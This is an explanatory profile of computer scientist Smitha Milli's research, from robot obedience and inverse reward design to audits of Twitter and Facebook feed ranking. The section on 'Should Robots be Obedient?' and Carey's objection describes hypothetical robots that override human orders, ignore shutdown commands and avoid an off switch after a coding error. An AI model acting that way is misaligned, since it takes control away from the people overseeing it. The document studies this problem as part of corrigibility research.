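# Smitha Milli: research career from reward learning to recommender systems

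## Education, fellowships and research posts

Smitha Milli, who uses they/them pronouns, is a computer scientist. They took a bachelor's degree and a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, held a postdoctoral post at Cornell Tech and then became a research scientist at Meta. Some of their first papers are about how a robot can work out what one person wants, while later ones are about how social media feeds and chatbots should serve users who disagree with one another. The main reason to follow Milli's career is that it spans both subjects, which have mostly had separate research communities.

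### Rewards, feeds and preferences

An AI system that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and so defines the system's goal. Writing a good one by hand is hard. For example, a rule that rewards a cleaning robot for each gram of dirt it picks up also rewards it for dumping the dirt and picking it up again. In reward learning, the system instead infers the reward function from what people do, say or choose. This requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to their wishes. If the system assumes every choice is deliberate, it will learn the wrong thing from someone who was tired or careless. Researchers call this kind of mistaken assumption misspecification.

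A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or films, for each user. Large platforms order posts mostly by engagement, which is measurable behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and shares. The software predicts how likely a user is to react to each post and puts the posts most likely to get a reaction at the top. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) call these ranking algorithms the backbone of the platforms and report that critics worry they favour sensational and polarising posts.

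Clicks are evidence of revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. This can differ from stated preference, which is what the person says they want when asked. For example, someone may open every post about a political quarrel, then tell a researcher that evening that they wish they had seen none of them. A feed that ranks by engagement will keep showing them quarrels because its scoring rule counts clicks but not regret.

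A recommender system already does a crude kind of reward learning, inferring what people want from their clicks and assuming too readily that a click reflects what they want. Anca Dragan, one of Milli's two PhD advisers, treats reward learning and recommendation as one problem. *Anca Dragan*, a profile from the University of California research institute CITRIS, describes her lab's work as getting agents to do what people actually want, and lists recommendation systems among those agents, alongside robots, cars and large language models. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) asks on a larger scale how such systems can "enact the values of the individuals and societies that they serve".

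### Berkeley

The CSAuthors database entry *Smitha Milli* lists at least 23 papers between 2016 and 2025. The earliest are a computational analysis of fan fiction and a paper on supplementing course material with open-access textbooks, which had little to do with reward learning or recommender systems. Both were published in 2016, when Milli was an undergraduate in electrical engineering and computer science.

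Milli turned to reward learning through undergraduate research with Dragan, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and their PhD student Dylan Hadfield-Menell. According to CHAI's *Spotlights*, a set of student profiles, the group worked on how to make robots obedient, but not too obedient, since people sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences. The resulting paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, went online on 28 May 2017.

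CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is a Berkeley research centre that Russell founded. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates its launch to August 2016 and quotes its focus as "to ensure that AI systems are beneficial to humans". That month Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, awarded the centre $5.6 million. Much of its early research concerned machines that are uncertain about their goals. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers had described how a robot might learn a person's values through cooperative instruction, and had shown that a robot uncertain about the value of outcomes is more likely to let a human switch it off.

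Milli's documented tie to CHAI is fairly loose. CHAI held weekly research meetings for Berkeley graduate students and profiled Milli as one of those students. In the same profile, CHAI calls Russell its founder, Dragan a principal investigator and Hadfield-Menell "a CHAI graduate student", but gives Milli no title. The working relationships continued after the meetings. Jonathan Stray of CHAI led the 2026 field experiment on social media feeds quoted above, and Milli and Hadfield-Menell are among its many authors. Stray and Hadfield-Menell had also co-written the 2022 synthesis on human values in recommender systems with people from Meta, Google and Spotify. So Milli was not the only person to move from CHAI's early problems to the ranking of posts.

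Milli interned at OpenAI in the summer of 2017. CHAI's profile, written during the first year of Milli's PhD, mentions the internship and a recently completed undergraduate degree, which places the start of the PhD in autumn 2017. Open Philanthropy described Milli as a second-year student in May 2019, which is consistent with that date.

Dragan and Moritz Hardt co-supervised Milli's PhD. Dragan's lab builds models of how people make decisions, so that machines can learn from them. Hardt, now a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, works on the foundations of machine learning and algorithmic decision-making "with a focus on social questions". Milli's publications from 2019 and 2020 touch on both areas. Some analyse how a system can make wrong inferences about the person it is learning from. Others concern strategic behaviour, where people change what they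 do because they know how a system will evaluate them. The word "engagement" first appears in a title in 2021, so Milli's interest in platforms began before the PhD ended.

Moritz Hardt's home page lists Milli as a former student with a 2022 PhD but doesn't give the dissertation's title. The CSAuthors database, which has a category for PhD theses, has no thesis under Milli's name.

Several of the later papers use data from Twitter, but none of Milli's published biographies mentions a post at the company. The biographies are only three or four sentences long and could easily leave out an internship or a short contract. The connection on record is through Hardt, whose conflict-of-interest statement lists a consulting agreement with Twitter from 2019 to 2021, at 20 per cent of his time, and unrestricted research gifts from the company in 2019 and 2020, which UC Berkeley administered.

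### Who paid for the PhD

Two fellowships supported Milli at Berkeley, according to *Smitha Milli*, a biography for Yale's Institute for Foundations of Data Science. One was a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays a three-year stipend to students early in their graduate training in science and engineering. The biography doesn't give a date for the award.

Milli's other fellowship came from Open Philanthropy in May 2019. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, the organisation announced eight fellows, chosen from more than 175 applicants, and estimated their total funding at about $2,325,000 over five years, or roughly $290,000 each. The total could change with tuition and exchange rates. Lydia Liu, another of Hardt's students, was in the same class.

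Open Philanthropy explained the programme by saying that AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, most likely for the better but with significant risks. It chose fellows partly for academic excellence and careful reasoning, and partly because they wanted to focus their research on the large-scale, long-term effects AI might have on the world. Fellows had "a broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable, and the organisation planned gatherings once or twice a year so that they would get to know one another.

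Open Philanthropy continued to fund Milli as the subject of the research changed. In 2020 it granted $370 for Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning, a virtual workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, the same heading as the fellowship. Open Philanthropy then funded the postdoc as well, supporting research on how people talk to each other online even though its interest in AI was mostly about long-run dangers.

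### Cornell Tech and Meta

Milli was a postdoctoral associate at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, according to *Smitha Milli*, a profile published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre at Columbia University that studies free speech. Others at Cornell Tech also worked on recommendation, including Nikhil Garg, an assistant professor whom MIT CSAIL's *AI4Society Seminar* introduces as a speaker on recommender systems that help people find jobs, schools and partners.

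None of the biographies gives dates for Milli's postdoc or move to Meta. Judging by the date of the PhD, the postdoc probably began in 2022. The move to Meta probably came before March 2025, the date the CSAuthors database gives for a paper on ranking online comments that Milli wrote as part of the work at Meta, with Manon Revel, Tyler Lu, Jamelle Watson-Daniels and Maximilian Nickel. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists the paper as an essay, beside a biography that still places Milli at Cornell Tech and is probably out of date.

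At Meta, Milli joined the AI and Society group of FAIR, the company's fundamental AI research team. Meta says the team aims for "advanced machine intelligence" that will improve the company's future products. Milli has worked there on pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems work for people with differing values and views. By the time of the Yale biography, Milli's research had also been mentioned in policy outlets and in testimony to the Financial Services Committee of the US House of Representatives.

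Milli was probably still at Meta at the end of 2026. In October 2026, Hardt's page of former students listed them at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that Meta set up in 2025 and that took in FAIR. Hardt had edited the page that year, since it also lists a company he co-founded in 2026, but he may not have checked every former student's job. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reported that Meta had explored cutting some teams by up to 60 per cent, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. It is unclear from these sources what happened to the AI and Society group.

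### How the stated aims changed

Milli's short biographies cover most of Milli's career, and each includes about a sentence on the purpose of the research, though biographies this short are weak evidence of anyone's thinking. The most recent, Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli*, was online in 2026 and is written in the first person. CHAI's was clearly written by someone other than Milli.

| Period | Publisher | Stated aim | Whose wishes count |
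|---|---|---|---|
| First year of the PhD, 2017–18 | CHAI | Systems that "have learned the right objectives and behavior" | "humans" |
| May 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Systems that are "more value-aligned" | "a user" |
| Postdoc, undated | Knight First Amendment Institute | Algorithms that "promote constructive conversation and bridge divides" | "people", with divides among them |
| Meta, undated | Yale FDS | "pluralistic alignment" | "people who hold diverse and differing viewpoints" |
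| Meta, online in 2026 | Foresight Institute | "pluralistic alignment and collective governance of AI systems" | Left open |

The biggest change across the profiles is in how they describe people. The first two focus on problems between a machine and its user. People are fallible, have "irrationalities" and adapt strategically to the system, but neither profile mentions that one person's wishes might conflict with another's. CHAI wrote of "the right objectives" as though there were only one set. From Cornell Tech onwards, the biographies focus on disagreements among people and no longer describe them as fallible or irrational.

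The term "alignment" appears in 2019 as "value-aligned", is absent from the Cornell Tech biography, and returns at Meta as "pluralistic alignment". The phrase "machine learning systems" occurs in the CHAI, Open Philanthropy and Yale texts, which suggests that Milli still saw the work as a question of how to build such systems, even as the problems came to look more political. The latest addition, "collective governance", concerns who decides what a system does, which is different from finding out what its users want.

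Some of the difference between the biographies is probably tact, since a funder worried about advanced AI and an institute devoted to free speech want to hear different things. The publication list makes the break in Milli's research look less sharp. Work on engagement appears in 2021, during the PhD, well before any biography mentions divides among people. Later work also has links to the earlier research. Dragan is a co-author of Milli's essay on divisive content for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a paper from October 2025, returns to the data from which AI systems learn what people prefer.

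## Formal models of obedience, reward learning and strategic behaviour

Milli's early papers are mostly mathematical. Each describes a simple hypothetical situation, specifies the information and goals of the people and machines in it, and proves what follows. Several add simulations, and a few reuse data that others had collected.

### Should a robot follow orders?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how much is lost when a robot always obeys. It introduces the question with two examples involving a self-driving car. The car should give up control when its owner takes the wheel because it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual mode by accident.

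In their model, a person supervises a robot over many rounds. Each round offers a new set of actions, each described by numbers called features. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The person orders an action, and the robot then takes either that action or a different one. Both get the same reward, so the robot has no separate objective.

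The person sometimes gives bad orders. The chance that they order a given action rises exponentially with its reward, and a rationality parameter, β, sets how noisy the orders are. The person always orders the best action as β approaches zero, and orders at random when β is very large. Because the person orders better actions more often, each order is evidence about the weights.

The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot carries out the order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward, on average, the robot's choice produces than the action the person ordered. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0.

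The optimal robot uses the orders so far to estimate how likely each possible set of weights is to be the true one, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is always one of its options. It departs from the order only when another action has a higher expected reward, so on average it can't do worse than a robot that always obeys. It may still overrule a good order in a single round.

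If the person is perfectly rational, the optimal robot always obeys, because every order is the best action under the true weights. The robot can rule out any weights that would make another action better, so the ordered action is best under all the weights that remain. If the person makes mistakes, the robot gradually learns the true weights, provided it gave them some probability at the start. It can then recognise the mistakes, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best one. It gains most from people who err often, but learns more slowly from them because their orders are less reliable evidence.

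A robot that works this way will never follow certain orders. The paper's example has three actions, with features [-1,-1], [0,0] and [1,1]. Call the sum of the two weights *s*. The rewards are then −*s*, 0 and *s*. The third action is best if *s* is positive, the first is best if *s* is negative, and all three tie if *s* is zero. No weights make the middle action better than both others, so the robot treats an order for it as a mistake.

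That is the right response only if the features cover everything the person cares about. Suppose the three actions set a room to cold, mild or hot, and both features rise with temperature. The robot can represent "hotter is better" and "colder is better" but not "mild is best", so it cannot learn that preference however often someone asks for a mild room.

Milli and colleagues ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and a rationality parameter of 2, drawing the weights and features at random. Their simulated robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable. It earned more than an obedient robot would have, and its obedience fell over time until it followed only the best orders. When the robot was given extra features, it was more obedient and still reached its full advantage over an obedient robot. When features were missing, it was less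 obedient than it should have been and sometimes earned less than it would have by always obeying. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

The maximum likelihood robot has two safety advantages over the optimal robot. It follows the first order it receives whenever some set of weights would make that order best, while the optimal robot may not if its starting beliefs favour a different action. Being wrong about β also doesn't change its actions, because the error scales all its estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

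The first of these properties lets the robot check whether its list of features is complete. It obeys the first ten orders and tests whether the weights it would infer from each order alone lead to the same action. If they often don't, the list is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

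The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience". The simulations support this only for people who behave according to the formula, and the paper notes that real people don't. The simulations can't show how often real users give orders that a robot should overrule.

### Carey's objection

Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an error in the robot's code can remove its reason to obey. He adapted Milli's model to allow for programming mistakes. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error in the code makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. Both are more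 than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about θ.

In 5 per cent of games the code is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The person never gains more than 2 in any game, so they can expect to lose whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on and ignores the order to shut down.

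Milli's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions from the orders. Carey also found that the ten-order check can fail if the software treats a good action and a bad action as the same one. The person chooses the good action every time, so the robot appears to predict the person's choices perfectly, but it performs the bad action once the check is over. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown commands permanently.

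Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module that overrides everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. In his game, hard-coding shutdown into the robot raises the expected value to 0.9. The problem returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, because a faulty robot will avoid them. He therefore also requires that the robot have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, but leaves open how to achieve this.

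The objection weakens the theorem more than it weakens the advice in Milli's paper. The paper had already warned that a robot with the wrong model may disobey when it shouldn't, and recommended obedience partly for that reason. Carey's example strengthens that recommendation, but it also shows that the check for misspecification catches only some errors. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Carey's research, describes his paper as a response to *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and his advisers, about robots that let people switch them off.

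Nayebi's later paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* addresses this problem formally. It gives the system five separate objectives, including deference to people and keeping the off switch available, and ranks them so that task reward can't outweigh deference. A sign error in the task reward alone should then no longer make the system ignore an order, although an error in the deference objective still could.

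### What did the designer mean?

A reward function is also a kind of order, and the person who writes it may get it wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths and keeping off the grass. She doesn't expect the robot to meet lava, so her reward function leaves lava out, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

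The paper's proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the intended reward:

P(w | p, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w, p, M)) / Z(w)

Here *p* is the reward Alice wrote, *M* is the training environment and *w* is a candidate for what she meant. P(w) is how probable *w* was beforehand. To find V, the robot works out how it would behave in *M* if it followed *p*, then scores that behaviour using *w*. In this paper a high β means the designer is good at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just because it gives high scores to everything.

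Two candidate reward functions might agree about dirt, grass and targets, but one ignores lava and the other takes off 100 points for it. The training environment has no lava, so both give the same score to anything the robot might do there, and V and Z are identical. If the two were equally probable before Alice wrote her reward, they remain so afterwards, so the robot learns nothing about lava from her reward, though it learns a good deal about grass.

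To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples candidate rewards and looks for a route that does well even under the worst of them, which normally takes it around the lava. Maximising the average reward wouldn't be enough, because the average doesn't show how much the candidates differ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map was 5 per cent lava. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. All the methods did worse when Alice's reward relied on software that sorted squares into known terrain types, because the software could mistake lava for a target.

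This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as "a giant pot of gold". The paper suggests that the robot ask the designer in such cases. The method works only if the candidates include something close to the intended reward, and the experiments were limited to weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the assumption about how designers choose rewards but allows any set of candidates over which Bayesian inference is feasible. Alice was simulated with a formula, so the experiments provide little evidence about the mistakes real engineers make.

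In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) later used one formula for written rewards, demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off. They treated each as a roughly rational choice from a set of options.

All these methods depend on a model of the person, and *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examined what happens when that model is wrong. Suppose a robot sees someone walk on the pavement and has to infer whether grass is forbidden. A literal robot assumes the person is just getting somewhere and would use the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed. If it began with even odds, it should now put the chance that grass is forbidden at two-thirds. A robot that assumes the person is teaching it should conclude that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. The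 paper proves that wrongly assuming people are teaching is always at least as bad as wrongly assuming they aren't, and can be worse. It then reanalyses demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who had been asked to teach, though that difference could be due to chance. People varied, and the teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of those asked to teach. A model can be better at predicting what people do and still be worse for inferring what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a literal robot can't become certain of the true goal from seeing one action that is best for it, however rational the person is, if every such action is also best for another goal. In the grass example, the robot can't get past two-thirds.

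Milli also studied human thinking directly, with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths. Their papers cover when a mind with limited time does best with only a few ways of making decisions, such as a fast one and a slow one.

### What it costs to prevent gaming

In reward-learning models, the person wants the machine to understand them, whereas a loan applicant mainly wants the loan and may open extra credit lines just to raise their credit score. Earlier research had looked for stricter decision rules that would protect institutions from such strategic behaviour. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018), written with both of Milli's PhD advisers, examined how much those rules burdened honest applicants.

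In the model, an institution estimates from each applicant's features how likely they are to be qualified, for example to repay a loan, and accepts everyone above a threshold. Applicants can make themselves look better at some cost, but doing so doesn't make them more likely to repay. Acceptance is worth 1 to them, so nobody takes on a cost above 1. The social burden is the minimum cost a qualified person must take on to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people.

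Suppose it costs 0.04 to raise an applicant's apparent likelihood of repaying by one percentage point. If nobody gamed the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 50 per cent. But anyone at 25 per cent or above can afford to reach 50, so the institution would accept many people who probably won't repay. It can prevent this by raising the threshold to 75 per cent, which only people whose true likelihood is at least 50 can afford to reach. It then accepts exactly the people it wanted, but those between 50 and 75 have to pay to raise their apparent likelihood to 75.

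The table shows the cost to four qualified people, two from group A and two from group B. Qualified people in group B tend to have lower estimates.

| Threshold | A, at 90% | A, at 70% | B, at 70% | B, at 50% | Social burden | Average for B minus average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

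Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of costs. Whenever the institution becomes more accurate than it would be with the 50 per cent threshold, the social burden rises. If one group's qualified members tend to have lower estimates, the gap between the groups also grows. A gap can also open between groups with identical estimates if changing them costs one group more. If group B had group A's estimates but each point cost it twice as much, its average cost at the 75 per cent threshold would be 0.20, compared with 0.10 for group A. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a threshold between the two extremes.

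The paper also uses 301,536 real credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, which is the theorem's condition. But the paper assumes how hard it is to raise a score, and the data don't record what anyone did to raise theirs, so the case study doesn't measure the burden itself.

Treating every change as gaming is another simplification, since someone who pays off debts may become a better borrower. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) proved that designing a rule to encourage real improvement requires working out what causes what.

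### From loans to feeds

The 2018 paper briefly mentions ranking pages on a social network, where the number of likes may be informative but is easy to inflate. Ranking became Milli's main subject at Cornell Tech. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) points out that most widely used recommender systems predict several behaviours, multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results. Employees usually choose the weights by experiment and judgement. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and its staff found that the heavy weight on angry reactions led to more misinformation and toxicity.

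The paper models one user and two producers, one of whom offers something the user would value more on reflection. It considers three properties of each behaviour:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to show the behaviour towards the better item. Likes generally have more of it than clicks.
- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for producers to manipulate the behaviour, for example with a clickbait headline.
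- Noisiness is how much the system's predictions of the behaviour vary with the data used to train it.

The first property, value-faithfulness, is the reward-learning question of what an action reveals about a person's wishes, and the second comes from the work on strategic behaviour. The best weight for the user on a behaviour is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. If likes separate the better item from the worse by 3 points with a variance of 6, and clicks separate them by 1 point with a variance of 1, then likes get a weight of 0.5 and clicks a weight of 1. Clicks get more weight, even though they are a poorer sign of value, because the system predicts them more reliably.

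In the model, strategy-robustness makes no difference to the user. Manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they put the same effort into it and the ranking stays as it was. The producers are worse off because each has to spend effort to keep up, and they would do better if the platform favoured behaviours that are hard to manipulate. This result depends on the assumption that manipulation doesn't change the items themselves. Milli and colleagues quote leaked Facebook documents in which European political parties complained that the ranking had pushed them towards negative messages and more extreme policies. In that case strategic behaviour changed what users read, which the model rules out.

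The December 2024 version of the paper adds a test on records of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The test calculates weights for six reactions from one month of 2017 and uses them to rank the next month's popular links. Because Facebook doesn't record how much people valued a link, the test uses a "love" reaction as the sign of value and rates other reactions by how closely they track it. This is a simplified form of a method Milli had earlier applied to Twitter. The paper's weights produced more value by this measure than Facebook's weights or weights that ignored noise. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, although the weights weren't designed to produce either result.

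The results for misinformation and site quality are the stronger evidence because they rest on ratings by fact-checkers and experts. The result for user value depends on the assumption about love reactions, which could equally mean that someone agrees with a story or likes the person who posted it. Nobody saw the re-ranked links, so the test doesn't show whether users would have been more satisfied with them or reacted in the same way, or what publishers would have done to win more love reactions.

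## Studies of Twitter and other live platforms

Milli moved into recommender systems through an internship at Twitter during their PhD. They then studied real users of Twitter, and later of Facebook and Reddit, instead of simulated people who choose according to a formula.

### Estimating value from behaviour

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020), co-written with Luca Belli, who worked at Twitter, came out of the internship. The paper treats a post's value to the user as a hidden variable and each behaviour as imperfect evidence of it, since a user may reply to a post out of anger.

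*Inverse Reward Design* had treated a written reward in much the same way, but it needed a formula for how designers choose rewards. The Twitter method instead needs one behaviour, called the anchor, whose meaning the designer assumes. On Twitter, the anchor was "See less often", an option users could click on a notification. Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value. They applied the method to notifications chosen by Twitter's software, using three days of data from millions of users.

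A simplified example shows how an anchor helps. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and users value half of them. Users reply to 2 per cent of the notifications they mark "See less often". If the marked notifications are typical of the 500 that users don't value, about 10 of those 500 get a reply. If users send 100 replies in total, the other 90 go to notifications they value, so a notification that gets a reply has a 90 per cent chance of being valued.

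In reality, the notifications that people mark are not typical, because people often open one before deciding they want fewer like it. Suppose users had opened 60 per cent of the marked notifications but only 200 of all 1,000. The same calculation would give 300 openings in the half that users don't value and minus 100 in the other half. When Milli and colleagues tried a model that ignored all such links between behaviours, almost all its estimates were negative.

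Their final model accounts for people opening a notification before judging it. The table compares it with a version that leaves out this link but includes others, such as having to open a tweet before replying. Each figure is the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given one behaviour and an assumed starting probability of 0.5.

| Behaviour | Without the link | With the link |
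|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification inside the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Clicked a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The model can also account for combinations of behaviours. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the user came in through the notification (0.906), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked it (0.641). A ranking rule that adds up weighted behaviours can't make that distinction.

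Milli and colleagues couldn't judge the measure by engagement figures, because they had designed it to differ from engagement. Instead, they used a handbook on educational and psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should. They checked one of these, internal structure, by seeing whether the behaviours came out in a sensible order, with retweets above replies and replies above clicks. This is fairly weak evidence, since they had added the link in the table after an earlier version gave implausible results.

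They discussed the other four kinds of evidence but didn't test them. It remained unknown whether Twitter's buttons capture enough of what people care about, whether people press them for the assumed reasons, and whether the estimates match what users say in surveys. They also didn't report whether users were less likely to complain or leave when Twitter ranked by estimated value. The estimates rely on a rough assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. They warned that an algorithm trained to get clicks may increase them without giving users anything more valuable.

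### Comparing users who choose different settings

Platforms usually measure the effect of a feature by switching it on for a random group of users, often without asking them. If users can switch the feature off themselves, a platform could instead compare those who keep it with those who don't. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021), Milli, Belli and Hardt tested this alternative on four Twitter features for which the company also had randomised experiments. Each comparison covered millions of users.

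In the randomised experiments, personalised phone notifications, personalised emails and the ranked timeline all increased the time people spent on Twitter. The comparisons of self-selected users gave the opposite result, even after adjustments for characteristics such as account age and number of followers. For the fourth feature, which filtered out low-quality notifications, both methods showed a fall in users blocking strangers, but the comparison of self-selected users overstated it by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

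People who switch personalisation off may be heavy users, or they may be the few who enjoy Twitter more without it. In the second case, the setting works as intended but the comparison misleads. To correct for this, researchers would need a good model of what each user wants, but the lack of one is a major reason for giving users control. Milli and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". Randomised experiments avoid this problem, though *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that they too depend on assumptions about what researchers measure.

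### The Twitter audit

The experiments showed that Twitter's ranked timeline kept people on the site for longer. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked whether people also said they wanted the tweets the timeline showed them. CHAI funded the study, according to an earlier version posted online (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

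Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. Each could take part once in each of four waves. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, covering the screen so that the participant couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

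For every tweet, participants said which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, said whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, and reported how it made them feel about each side.

This design separates two explanations for an angry feed. People may choose to follow angry accounts, but those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so that choice alone wouldn't explain a difference between the feeds. Or people may want the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them, in which case they should say they prefer the tweets the ranking picks.

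The table shows the main effects of the ranked feed compared with the chronological one. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | – | +0.24 |
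| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but wanted the political ones less. The second explanation therefore fails for politics, though the evidence suggests users have little reason to complain about the ranking of tweets on other subjects.

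Milli and colleagues had registered all 26 outcomes and their analysis plan in advance, and the significant results remained significant after a correction for testing so many outcomes. The results were similar when GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, labeled the tweets in place of the participants. One of their five predictions was wrong. The ranked feed made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, reasoning that Twitter would want people to enjoy their visits and return.

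### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see tweets like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and out-group animosity.

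But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. The fall in animosity came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by Twitter's ranking. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be more pleasant without making them fairer to their opponents.

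The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The tie-break is a small change to a ranking based on individual wishes, but it adds a judgement about what is good for people collectively.

The simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so it is weak evidence of what a platform could do with its full supply of posts. Half of the tweets had come from Twitter's engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. Another study had found the opposite on Facebook for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own side in politics may be more deliberate than other kinds of group bias.

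Economists often trust revealed preferences more than stated ones, because people may not act on what they tell a survey, or may give the answer they think researchers want. The audit shows that what people say they want differs from what Twitter's ranking gives them, but it doesn't show that the survey answers are the better guide to their interests.

### Did the feed change people's politics?

The audit's participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. Of the participants, 53 per cent were aged 18 to 34 and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 33 and 43 per cent in a 2020 national survey. They had to read and rate every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many.

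The audit also covers only a little over two weeks, and participants reported their feelings straight after reading each tweet, so it can't show whether those feelings lasted. It can't measure how the ranking had already affected the chronological feed by influencing whom people follow and rewarding certain kinds of tweet. If users had learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking favoured such tweets, both feeds would contain more anger and the comparison would understate the ranking's effect.

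Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, conducted with Meta, had looked for lasting changes in affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own political side and the other side. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, measured attitudes between two weeks and three months later, and found no significant change in affective polarisation. Other experiments in the series, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, found no significant change either.

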